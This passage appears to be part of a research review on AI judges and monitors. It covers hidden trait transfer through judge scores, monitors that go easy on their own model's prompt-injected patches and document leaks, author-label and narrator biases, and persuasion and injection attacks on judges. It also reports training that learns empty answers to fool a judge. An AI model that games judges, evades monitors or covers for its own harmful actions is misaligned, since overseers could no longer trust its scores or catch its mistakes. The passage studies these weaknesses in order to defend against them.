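where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the model's answers. Each bracket asks whether the answers written for one person would score as well as the answers written for the other, if both were about the same person. Any constant that belongs to a prompt appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. This method had the highest ratings from the AI judges, though no method kept the model as even-handed as it was before GRPO. The experiments used one reward model and one model with 4 billion parameters,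 so the size of the bonus may be very different elsewhere.

Tailoring is sometimes appropriate. In 379 of the pairs, the detail changes what a correct answer contains, for instance when a user asks for notable women film-makers. Personalised reward models such as SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM use a description of a particular user, inferred from earlier preferences, to score answers as that user would. The description is useful only if its effect on the score depends on the answer, because adding the same constant to every score would leave the ranking the same for every user.

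### A preference that travels through meaningless text

The judges' preferences described so far concerned visible features of the answers, such as friendliness or tailored advice. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's preference could pass to another model when the answers contain nothing related to it. In earlier experiments that the paper summarises, a "student" model picked up a "teacher" model's traits by training on number sequences that the teacher had written. In the new experiment, the student trains on its own text and receives only scores from the judge.

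The student writes a list of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. The judge is a copy of the same model that has either a system prompt saying it loves a certain animal or had extra training to prefer that animal. The reward is the log-likelihood of the list, a measure of how probable the text is under the judge, rather than a written grade. GRPO standardises these scores within groups of eight lists and uses them to update the student for 80 steps. Lists that contain the animal's name, or break the format in other ways, get the lowest score in their group.

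Training also changes a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore ran the students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts, one under a judge that prefers animal $T$ and the other under a judge that prefers animal $E$. They measured each student's margin $B$, the average log-probability of $T$'s name minus that of $E$'s in answers to questions about favourite animals. Transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes:

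$$S = \tfrac12\big[(B_{T,80} - B_{T,0}) - (B_{E,80} - B_{E,0})\big].$$

In one otter–beaver condition, the student under the otter judge changed by −0.0957 on average over the first eight pairs, and the student under the beaver judge by −0.1387. Both moved away from otters, but the otter judge's student moved less, so $S$ is +0.0215. Without the paired run, the otter judge would have appeared to make its student like otters less.

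The full design has 48 conditions, which combine two student models (Llama with 1 billion parameters and Qwen with 1.7 billion), two ways of giving the judge its preference (a persona in the system prompt or extra training), two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two conditions dropped out because the untrained student produced too few valid lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer toward the judge's preference at a 5% false discovery rate, meaning that about 5% of such findings should be false alarms. Nine of the 17 used a persona and eight used extra training. One more persona condition narrowly missed the 5% level but met Kim and Choi's looser 10% criterion.

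The tests could easily miss a small effect, so a cell without established transfer may still have some. Cells had between 8 and 28 pairs of runs, and all the established ones had at least 16. Kim and Choi therefore checked the additional runs separately. Transfer was in the judge's direction in 27 of the 35 cells with additional runs, which would rarely happen by chance ($p = 0.002$). A stricter correction for multiple testing leaves 10 established cells.

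The strongest persona cell, warbler against slug, contained some meaningful content. Early in training, 13% to 18% of the Qwen student's lists contained words like "squishy" and "gooey", and the slug judge favoured them. The other 17 cells remain established if this one is excluded. Six of the established cells used only numbers, so they couldn't contain such words.

The effects are very small. Average transfer in the 18 cells was 0.035, which changes the ratio of the two names' probabilities by a factor of $e^{2S} \approx 1.07$. If one student were equally likely to choose either animal, its partner would choose the judge's favourite about 51.7% of the time. The students' written answers changed even less. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found a shift toward the judge's animal in two, each under one percentage point by the same half-difference measure. Neither was significant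 after correction for testing 12 cells.

### Four conditions for transfer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and the preference can be lost at any of them. In the first stage, emission, the preference has to show up in the judge's scores. In 45 of the 46 cells, scores for the same lists differed more between judges that prefer different animals than between judges that prefer the same animal but have differently worded prompts or different extra training. With invented words, the judges favoured strings that share letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the judges slightly favoured larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size.

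Much of this comes from the animal's name being in the prompt, whatever the prompt says about it. Changing "love" to "hate" left most of the number preferences in place, with correlations of 0.86 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. Of the six training cells for each version of the sentence, transfer toward the animal appeared in five when the prompt said the judge loved it, three when it said the judge hated it, and two when it said the judge had read about it. An operator can't assume that a persona's hidden effect will match its stated attitude.

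The second stage, absorption, depends on the student. Reinforcing one list changes parameters that the student also uses for other text, so it can slightly raise or lower the probability of an animal's name. To a first approximation, one training step produces a transfer of

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, $c_i$ is a list, $d(c_i)$ is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges assign to it, and $k(c_i)$ is how much reinforcing that list raises the margin $B$. Suppose a list has an advantage of 1.02 under the otter judge and 0.98 under the beaver judge, so $d = 0.02$. If reinforcing it happens to favour otters, it contributes a little positive transfer. If it happens to favour beavers, the otter judge's extra approval pushes the student the wrong way.

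This is again the part of the reward that depends on the answer, but much smaller. The difference between the judges makes up only 0.4% to 4% of their total effect on the scores. Standardisation doesn't remove this difference, because it changes which lists in a group score slightly higher.

Absorption is the correlation between $d$ and $k$. Averaged over several versions of each judge, it correlated at 0.49 with transfer across 35 cells, so it helps predict transfer but is far from decisive. The cell with the highest absorption, 0.421, had almost no transfer.

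The third stage, which Kim and Choi call transfer, is accumulation over the 80 steps. As the student changes, it writes different lists, and the relation between $d$ and $k$ can weaken, appear or reverse. In recorded runs, the sign of this relation late in training matched the sign of the final result in 51 of 102 pairs, the rate expected by chance.

The last stage is the student's behaviour, which a higher margin doesn't necessarily change, partly because an animal's name can appear in several forms. The student usually begins a direct answer with the capitalised singular. In one warbler–slug cell, training raised the probability of that form and lowered the probability of the plural. A sloth–lemur cell had about twice as much transfer, but the transfer didn't extend to the capitalised singular, and the student's choices didn't change.

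### Removing the difference between the judges

To check that the scores carry the preference, Kim and Choi split the reward into the part that both judges share and the part on which they differ. They trained on

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{own}} + r_{\text{other}}}{2} + \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary reward. With $\alpha = 0$ both students get the same reward, so the judge's own preference has no influence.

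Setting $\alpha$ to 0 eliminated transfer in two sloth–lemur cells, lowering it from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004. Training otherwise went on normally, as the students moved about as far from their starting point as before and their lists were just as valid.

This result was close to guaranteed, however, because students with the same reward can differ only by chance, so $S$ should be zero on average. The test mainly checks the measurement, and the −0.034 shows how large a chance result can be with eight pairs. The prediction that setting $\alpha$ to 2 would increase transfer could more easily have failed. Transfer rose to 0.118 in one cell and fell to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

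### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

A model's preference for an animal is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits a developer would not want. They told one judge in its system prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told its partner that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 cells had 40 pairs of runs.

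The table shows average transfer at the end of training divided by its standard deviation between pairs, so it measures how consistent the shift was rather than how large. A positive number means the student moved toward the first trait in the pair, the direction its judge would favour. The six values above 0.4 or below -0.4 are statistically significant.

| Student and list | Rude / polite | Harsh / gentle | Persuasive / neutral |
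|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, invented words | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57 | 0.62 | −0.41 |

Four of the six established effects moved the student toward the trait its judge loved, and two moved it away. Both exceptions occurred when the Qwen student wrote numbers. It described itself as more polite when trained with the judge that loved rudeness than with that judge's partner, and as more neutral when trained with the judge that loved persuasiveness than with that judge's partner. The persuasive–neutral effect was initially in the judge's direction but reversed during training.

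The measures of behaviour gave mixed results. In the same rude–polite cell, the probabilities of complete answers moved toward rudeness at some steps, even though the main measure moved toward politeness. The choices implied by these probabilities followed the judge in three of the cells, by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi describe the transfer of rudeness and harshness as a safety risk. The experiment shows that such a trait can pass through text that seems unrelated to it, but not that the resulting model is noticeably rude.

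The animal cells also had two apparent reversals, both with a Llama student and personas for elephants and tigers, but neither was established. In the one with numbers, Kim and Choi tried two other wordings of the same preference on the same eight pairs. Transfer was −0.043 with the original sentence and +0.002 and +0.013 with the alternatives. The reversal seems specific to the original wording, which is another reason to test a persona in several wordings.

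In ordinary training, where the student writes real answers, a judge that favors harsh answers can influence the student more directly by giving them higher scores, as the tutor persona did for friendly ones. Kim and Choi's experiment concerns the much weaker influence that would remain if a developer removed every visibly harsh answer.

### Judges from other models

In all of these results, the judge was a version of the student's starting model. Kim and Choi then had the Qwen model judge the Llama student and the Llama model judge the Qwen student, in all 46 animal cells. The preferences still showed in the scores in 45 cells, but no cell met the criterion for transfer. Average transfer was 0.0021 (95% interval −0.0010 to 0.0052), compared with 0.0161 when the judge and student were the same model. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no transfer to about a third of the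 original effect.

Larger judges gave the same result. In eight cells with established transfer, Kim and Choi replaced the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model, once from the student's family and once from the other. None of the 16 combinations met the criterion. Each larger judge favored different lists from the student's own judge, and the score differences of the two judges correlated at 0.12 or less.

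This suggests that the hidden route matters mainly when a model, or a close copy of it, scores its own training answers. Using a different model as the judge looks like a reasonable precaution against it. This does not protect against a judge that openly prefers harsh answers, because any student model can learn from a difference that is visible in the answers.

The form of the reward probably matters too. When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, transfer hardly changed in two cells, so the order of the lists is enough to pass on a preference. But a judge that wrote grades from 1 to 10 would give many lists the same grade, and might lose most of that order because the differences between lists are so small. Kim and Choi did not test written grades, and their student models were far smaller than current frontier models.

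Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training begins. A developer would have the judge score a sample of the student's own answers twice, once with a persona that states a trait and once with a persona that states the opposite trait, and then measure emission and absorption. In the 12 cells with undesirable traits, the three with the lowest absorption showed no transfer at any point, and in the other nine, transfer began in the direction that absorption predicted. The check is much worse at predicting the final outcome. For the animal cells, a classifier based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be established about 57% of the time, while always predicting "no" would have been right 61% of the time.

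## How verdicts change with who seems to have done the work

Kim and Choi's results give one reason to be wary of using a copy of a model to judge it. Khullar and colleagues found another, which they call self-attribution bias. A model rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it.

### One patch in three layouts

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch (a set of changes to a program) and the operator wants a score for its correctness. In the baseline format, the software opens a new conversation and pastes the patch into a user message. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the user asks the model to write the patch and rate it in one reply.

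An experimenter can put a patch from another source in an assistant message, so Khullar and colleagues distinguish on-policy tests, where the model rates work it has just generated, from off-policy tests, where the work comes from another model or a person.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, up to GPT-5. For correctness, they had the models fix real software issues and checked each patch with the project's own tests. For security, the researchers planted comments in the code that steered the models towards unsafe patches, and kept only the cases where a model complied. The two computer-use tasks were a set of 200 prewritten scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, and an office simulation in which an agent could leak confidential documents.

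### What the layout does to the ratings

In the correctness test, the AUROC for a model's ratings of its own patches fell from 0.99 in the baseline format to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

A model might miss the flaws in its own patch because it misunderstood the problem when it wrote it. That can't explain this drop, since in a new conversation the ratings separated the model's successes from its failures almost perfectly. General leniency can't explain it either, because adding a point to every rating would leave their order unchanged. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, so the judge's discrimination got worse. If the ratings follow two normal distributions with equal variance, then

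$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard normal curve below $z$. On that assumption $d'$ fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 in the previous-turn format and 1.7 in the same-turn format.

Monitors were also more lenient about security risks when the action appeared to be their own. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a patch in which the model had followed a prompt injection. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format and 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

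Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the test of harmful code, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. It sometimes did, which they think may be because the exchange as a whole then looked less like the model's own work.

### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a monitor

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of labelled examples, because the set is easy to reuse and simplifies comparing monitors. When Khullar and colleagues inserted patches that another model had written, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and the same-turn formats. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the format does not make the monitor worse.

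The monitor in this comparison may have changed along with the author. According to the caption to the plotted ratings, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. But the researchers also tested many pairs of author and reviewer, and measured how much each reviewer's ratings changed between the baseline and previous-turn formats. The increases were concentrated in pairs where a model reviewed its own work.

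The consequences can be serious if the developer also uses the fixed set to choose a threshold. With the normal distributions above, the developer might set the threshold so that the monitor approves 5% of failing patches. If the AUROC then drops from 0.99 to 0.89 in use, entirely because failing patches get higher ratings, the monitor will approve about 46% of them. Real distributions are surely messier, but a monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be far from its intended error rate.

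The effect sometimes appears with fixed examples too. Ratings moved noticeably in the 200 computer-use scenarios, none of which the models had generated. When models rated ethics essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten were harsher on average, by as much as 2.42 points, if the layout implied that the model itself was the author. A test on inserted material can therefore be wrong about both the direction and the size of the bias. It is safer to have the model generate the work and then rate it in the format the operator will use.

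### Leniency without collusion

A monitor that lets its own model's harmful actions through can look like it is colluding, and researchers who study deceptive AI worry that copies of a model might deliberately cover for each other. Khullar and colleagues argue that their models were very unlikely to be doing this, and the baseline results support them. A monitor trying to protect its own patches would also have a reason to approve them in a new conversation, if it could recognise them, but there the models rated their failures low. A self-monitor's leniency towards its own work is therefore poor evidence of scheming, and the monitor may be unsafe even if it isn't scheming.

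Ordinary training may explain part of the effect. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in a user message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in own answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Tsui also searched example conversations developers use to train chat models for phrases such as "wait" and "hold on". The typical example in ordinary collections had none, while collections of reasoning text had many. Training one small model on 5,306 short reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%, so exposure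 to self-correction in training clearly matters.

Role markers also seem to influence verdicts directly. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Tsui found a direction in the activations that distinguishes an error in the user's message from the same error in the model's answer. Moving the activations towards the "user" end made the models correct more of their own errors. The test can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position, though, because when the error is in the user's message, the model also gets a new turn to respond.

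This is only a partial account of self-attribution bias. Tsui's models had to correct errors without being asked, while the models in the monitoring experiments were asked directly for a rating. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*, yet extra reasoning did not reliably help the monitors. Tsui also found a large effect with inserted errors, but such errors caused almost no effect in the code-correctness test. A model's failure to correct its own errors and its leniency in rating its own work may have different causes.

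### Labels that name an author or a date

An operator can also tell the judge outright who did the work, but this had little effect on the monitors Khullar and colleagues tested. They used the baseline format and changed only the stated author of an insecure patch (the judge itself, another model, or nobody). Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

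Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) reached a very different conclusion about labels in *The Silent Judge*. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better response in 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. A line after the responses gave each one an invented origin (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or an invented date (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the labels without moving the responses.

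The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose the first response when that response had the first label in the pair than when it had the second.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human / language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human / unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Language model / unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
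| 2025 / 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

On the explanations, GPT-4o also favoured an expert over an unknown source by 18 points. Marioriyad and colleagues describe a hierarchy with experts at the top, then humans, language models and unknown sources. The shifts are consistent in direction, but their sizes don't fit a simple scale. If Gemini ranked unknown authors below language models, its largest gap on the stories should be between human and unknown authors, but that gap was only 6 points. The smallest shifts also come from a net change of three or four pairs.

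None of the judges' written justifications mentioned a label. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness, so an operator who read them would have found nothing wrong. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), tested six judges on more kinds of label and found that some justifications did mention them. When Qwen3-235B judged the explanations, it mentioned the dates in 57% of its justifications and still favoured the newer label by 32 points. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46%, although that label moved its choices by only 3 points. Justifications are therefore a poor guide to a label's influence, whether or not they mention the label.

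Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't check a claim might sensibly give some weight to an expert's word. It's harder to justify rating a story higher because a human wrote it.

### Why stated authorship matters in some tests and not others

Much of the apparent conflict probably comes from how the studies measured the effect. *The Silent Judge* forced a choice between two responses with opposite labels, so a small bias could decide every close call. Suppose the judge's underlying scores for two responses typically differ by about a point (the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1), and one label adds a quarter of a point more than the other. Swapping the labels would then change how often the judge picks the first response by about 20 percentage points. If a monitor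 instead rated each response separately on a ten-point scale, the same bias would shift its rating by a quarter of a point, well within the range that Khullar and colleagues treat as weak.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because its ten judges rated one item at a time. Each item was a set of 20 story ideas that a model had picked from a list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. A label described the set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. Sets with the "own" label scored 0.43 higher on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of which model had picked the ideas. That is about 7% of the scale's range, compared with 5% for half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The two studies differ more in what they call the effect than in its size. However, all ten judges favoured the "own"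 label, while the monitors showed no such reliable pattern.

The effect also seems to depend on the task. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that three models' judgments of comments containing logical fallacies changed little whether the comments were attributed to a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. The 505 people in the same study were more easily misled when a comment was labelled as human-written. Labels may influence judges less when there is something definite to find, such as a security flaw or a fallacy, than when they are assessing originality. This can't be the whole explanation, since dates affected GPT-4o more on factual explanations than on stories.

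A label that names a brand also carries the brand's prestige, unlike a label such as "another model". In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini gave its highest preference score, 60.7%, to ChatGPT text falsely labeled as Claude's. A test that uses brand names may therefore measure the brands' reputations rather than a judge's attitude to its own work.

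Finally, an audit could report a negligible average effect for an author label that changes the verdict on a particular essay. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score four documents he had written, and changed only the author's name in the filename. The average difference between AI names and human or neutral ones was 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. But Sonnet scored one document 0.56 points lower under its own family's name than under a rival's, and another 0.75 points higher. Popov found the same mix of lower and higher scores in 90 texts that models had written.

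### When one party to a quarrel is "Me"

Complaints and incident reports usually come from someone involved, and the judge sees that person as the narrator. Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested whether judges blame a speaker less just for being the narrator in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*. They took Wikipedia discussions that end in a personal attack and replaced one speaker's username with "Me", changing nothing else. They then asked four models whether there had been an attack, who made it, and whose behaviour was more problematic.

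| Speaker shown as "Me" | Judge blames the attacker | Judge names the attacker | Judge detects an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.7% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
| The attacker | 58.5% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Someone else | 70.5% | 78.5% | 76.3% |

The share of verdicts that blamed the attacker varied by 12 points, while detection of the attack hardly changed. When Farzi and colleagues removed the final attack from the transcript, leaving the judge less evidence, the range for blame grew to 16.5 points. The comparison holds even though the attacker isn't always the person most at fault, because the conversation is the same in every row.

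With the attack visible, making the attacker "Me" reduced blame by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. Making another speaker "Me" produced an apparent improvement in the verdicts, mostly because models avoided choosing "Me" and so had one fewer suspect. When models had to name the attacker, the gain was 13.1 points with two speakers, where avoiding "Me" left only the right answer, and there was no gain with six.

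Farzi and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. The answer format may also explain it, because the model had to reply "Me" to blame the narrator, and that could read as the model's own confession. Attack detection, the only task with yes-or-no answers, was also the only one that showed no effect. Lettered answer options would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a person who files a complaint can become the narrator without access to the judge's prompt and without arguing anything to the judge. An operator can remove the difference by replacing "Me" with a neutral name before the judge reads the transcript, or can run both versions and send the case to a human reviewer if the verdicts differ.

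### A fresh context, and what it can't fix

A simple remedy for self-attribution bias is to use the baseline format and include whatever else the reviewer needs to know. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse the model's earlier processing of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that this saving is one reason developers are tempted by the weaker follow-up format.

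It is probably better not to name another author either. Eight of the ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues scored an item lower when a label attributed it to another model than when it had no label, by up to 0.52 points out of 7. If the label lowers every score equally, an operator who wants a more suspicious monitor could get the same effect by changing the threshold.

Direct evidence on whether a model finds more errors in a fresh context is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review the pieces. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

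| Review | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, once | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| New conversation, work and original request | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

A review in the new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not significantly better than a single review there ($p = 0.26$). The comparison with a single review excludes one run whose records Song could not verify, and including it would make the difference significant. The reviews also differed in language, with Korean used in the old conversation and English in the new one.

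The errors were also artificial, since Claude Opus 4.6 produced them deliberately for the test. Song's experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a fresh context helps with mistakes that a model makes without noticing. It does show that a fresh reviewer can miss nearly three quarters of the errors.

Starting a new conversation also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A reviewer from a different model family might catch errors these models missed, if it doesn't have the same gaps in knowledge.

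Removing too much of the conversation, however, deprives a monitor of context it needs. Whether an agent may delete a folder depends on what the user asked for, which can't be determined from the deletion command alone. Auto-review addresses this by giving a separate agent a compact transcript, but that leaves open how much of the monitored agent's own prose the transcript should include. Khullar and colleagues tested only short exchanges, so it is unknown how strongly a long transcript full of the model's own work would bring the bias back.

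## Text in the judged work that tries to sway the judge

The operator normally controls the judge's prompt and the layout of the conversation, but the evaluated party always writes its own submission. The judge has to read that submission, and a language model processes it and the operator's instructions as one sequence of tokens. The submission is therefore the most likely place for an outsider to attack.

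A student who submits a wrong maths solution could try persuasion, such as claiming that experts approve of the method, or prompt injection, such as commanding the judge to award full marks. A model in training can also get undeserved marks without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including wording that happens to mislead the judge. A filter that looks for commands may catch the injection, but it will miss a persuasive remark or an accidentally misleading answer.

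### Persuasive remarks in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions from six mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors, people checked them, and 14 judges scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers then added sentences that left the mathematics unchanged but used one of seven persuasion techniques: appeals to the judge's earlier verdicts, majority opinion, expert authority, the judge's identity as a logical evaluator, the writer's effort, pity, and vanity.

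The largest rise in mean score for any combination of judge, benchmark and technique in the main table was 8%, when the mean score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on 40 competition problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. Counting only the cases where a technique raised the mean score, the average rise ranged from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for appeals to earlier verdicts. These averages overstate the typical effect because they leave out the cases where the score fell. The mean score GPT-4o gave fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and appeals to majority opinion lowered it on all six benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues consider it good behaviour for a judge to mark down manipulative text.

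The more serious problem may be that the judges can pass wrong solutions even without persuasive text. In that condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions an average of 3.88 to 4.40 out of 5, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-4o gave them 2.58 to 3.29, though some of this may be fair credit for partly sound reasoning.

Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to persuasion. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8B version, though noise probably contributes to this count because it includes even tiny increases. Two techniques together had more effect than one. The most effective pair raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by an average of 7.8% across the benchmarks, compared with 2.4% for the best single technique. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make persuasion more effective,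 because it often used the persuasive claims to justify its scores.

The baseline solutions had no added sentence. Irrelevant text can also move a verdict, so some of the smaller shifts may have little to do with persuasion.

If an operator allows appeals, the evaluated party can also argue with the judge after the verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better response in 100 pairs, then challenged the choice. Almost no verdicts changed after a neutral request to reconsider, but 49% reversed when the challenge argued for the rejected response. In a second test, the challenge argued for a response picked without regard to the verdict. 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges moved no closer to the response it argued for than after a neutral request.

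These two results are hard to reconcile. If half the challenges in the second test opposed the verdict and 49% of those succeeded, while the others changed nothing, the share of verdicts for the favoured response should have risen by about 24 points, but it fell by 1.8. The safest conclusion is that a challenge can change a verdict but may not reliably produce the one the challenger wants.

### Style and safety judges

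A change of style can mislead a judge even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels barely changed. The table shows how four open safety judges did on the original answers and on the stories.

| Safety judge | Harmful answers missed (original / story) | Harmless answers flagged (original / story) |
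|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% / 36% | 22% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 70% | 10% / 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 2% | 12% / 18% |

Three of the judges missed more harm and raised fewer false alarms on the stories, as they would if the story format had raised their threshold for flagging. A higher threshold explains nearly all of the change for ShieldGemma, because $d'$, which measures how well a judge separates harmful answers from harmless ones, was about 1.3 for the original answers and 1.2 for the stories. For HarmBench's judge, $d'$ fell from 1.9 to 1.4, so it also got worse at telling the two apart. There were only 50 answers of each kind, so a single answer changes a rate by 2 percentage points and the smaller changes could be chance. Even so, a model that tends to answer in narrative form could look safer on a benchmark than it is.

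Eiras and colleagues also tried to mislead the judges by modifying harmful answers without removing the harmful content. A plain request for a safe verdict raised no judge's miss rate by more than 2 points. However, a modification that contained no instruction caused WildGuard to miss all 50 harmful answers, even though WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges on the originals. The same modification did not change the miss rate of HarmBench's judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary text and its resistance to instructions are therefore not good guides to how it will handle other manipulated text.

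### Instructions addressed to the judge

General-purpose models seem more likely than these specialised judges to obey outright instructions. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested four kinds of injection on five general-purpose models. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least 2 points or reversed a comparison. On average, attacks succeeded 45% of the time when placed in the submission and 59% of the time when they targeted the judge's own instructions. The gap ranged from 11.5 to 16.4 percentage points across the four kinds of injection and averaged about 14, though Al Masoud and colleagues give it as 15 in their survey.

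The higher success rate assumes that the attacker can edit the judge's prompt template, as a dishonest employee or an intruder in the evaluation software might. The gap is a good reason to control who can edit the template. But submissions aren't necessarily the smaller risk, because far more people can write one than can edit the template.

The attacks succeeded 25% to 46% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 48% to 74% of the time against three smaller open models. All five models are old, so these rates may be a poor guide to current frontier models. The success counts also include any changes that harmless added text would have caused.

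The operator's choices also affect how vulnerable a judge is. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a benchmark of 15 attacks and 12 models in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 points. They also report that judges that give scores are easier to fool than judges that compare two answers, because it is harder to find a single phrase that makes a comparing judge favor whichever answer contains it.

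People have tried to sway AI judges outside the laboratory. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described malware containing text meant to make AI models classify it as harmless. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls it the first documented case of its kind. The text failed against the models for which the company reports results. The sample looked like an unfinished component or a proof of concept, and the researchers could only guess at its author's motives, but it is evidence that malware writers have started to think about AI analysers.

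### Exploitation that training finds by accident

A model can learn to exploit a judge's weakness during training without being told about it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until they were only generic openings that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge consistently accepted them.

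In an invented example, a model writes eight answers to a hard question. Seven are honest attempts that reach the wrong result, and the judge gives them 0. The eighth stops after a generic opening, and the judge mistakenly gives it 1. Under GRPO, the empty answer then has an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest attempt about −0.38. Training therefore makes empty answers more likely, which gives the judge more chances to repeat its mistake in later groups. The model can learn to exploit the mistake this way without planning to or knowing what the judge is.

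Zhao and colleagues submitted ten responses with no content, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. On one set, for example, Claude accepted one of the responses 57.7% of the time. All these judges were given the correct answer, so providing an answer key does not guarantee that a judge will reject empty responses.

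To fix this weakness, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary graded examples. This judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and agreed with human graders about as well as a judge trained without the fragments did (a kappa of 0.90 versus 0.91).

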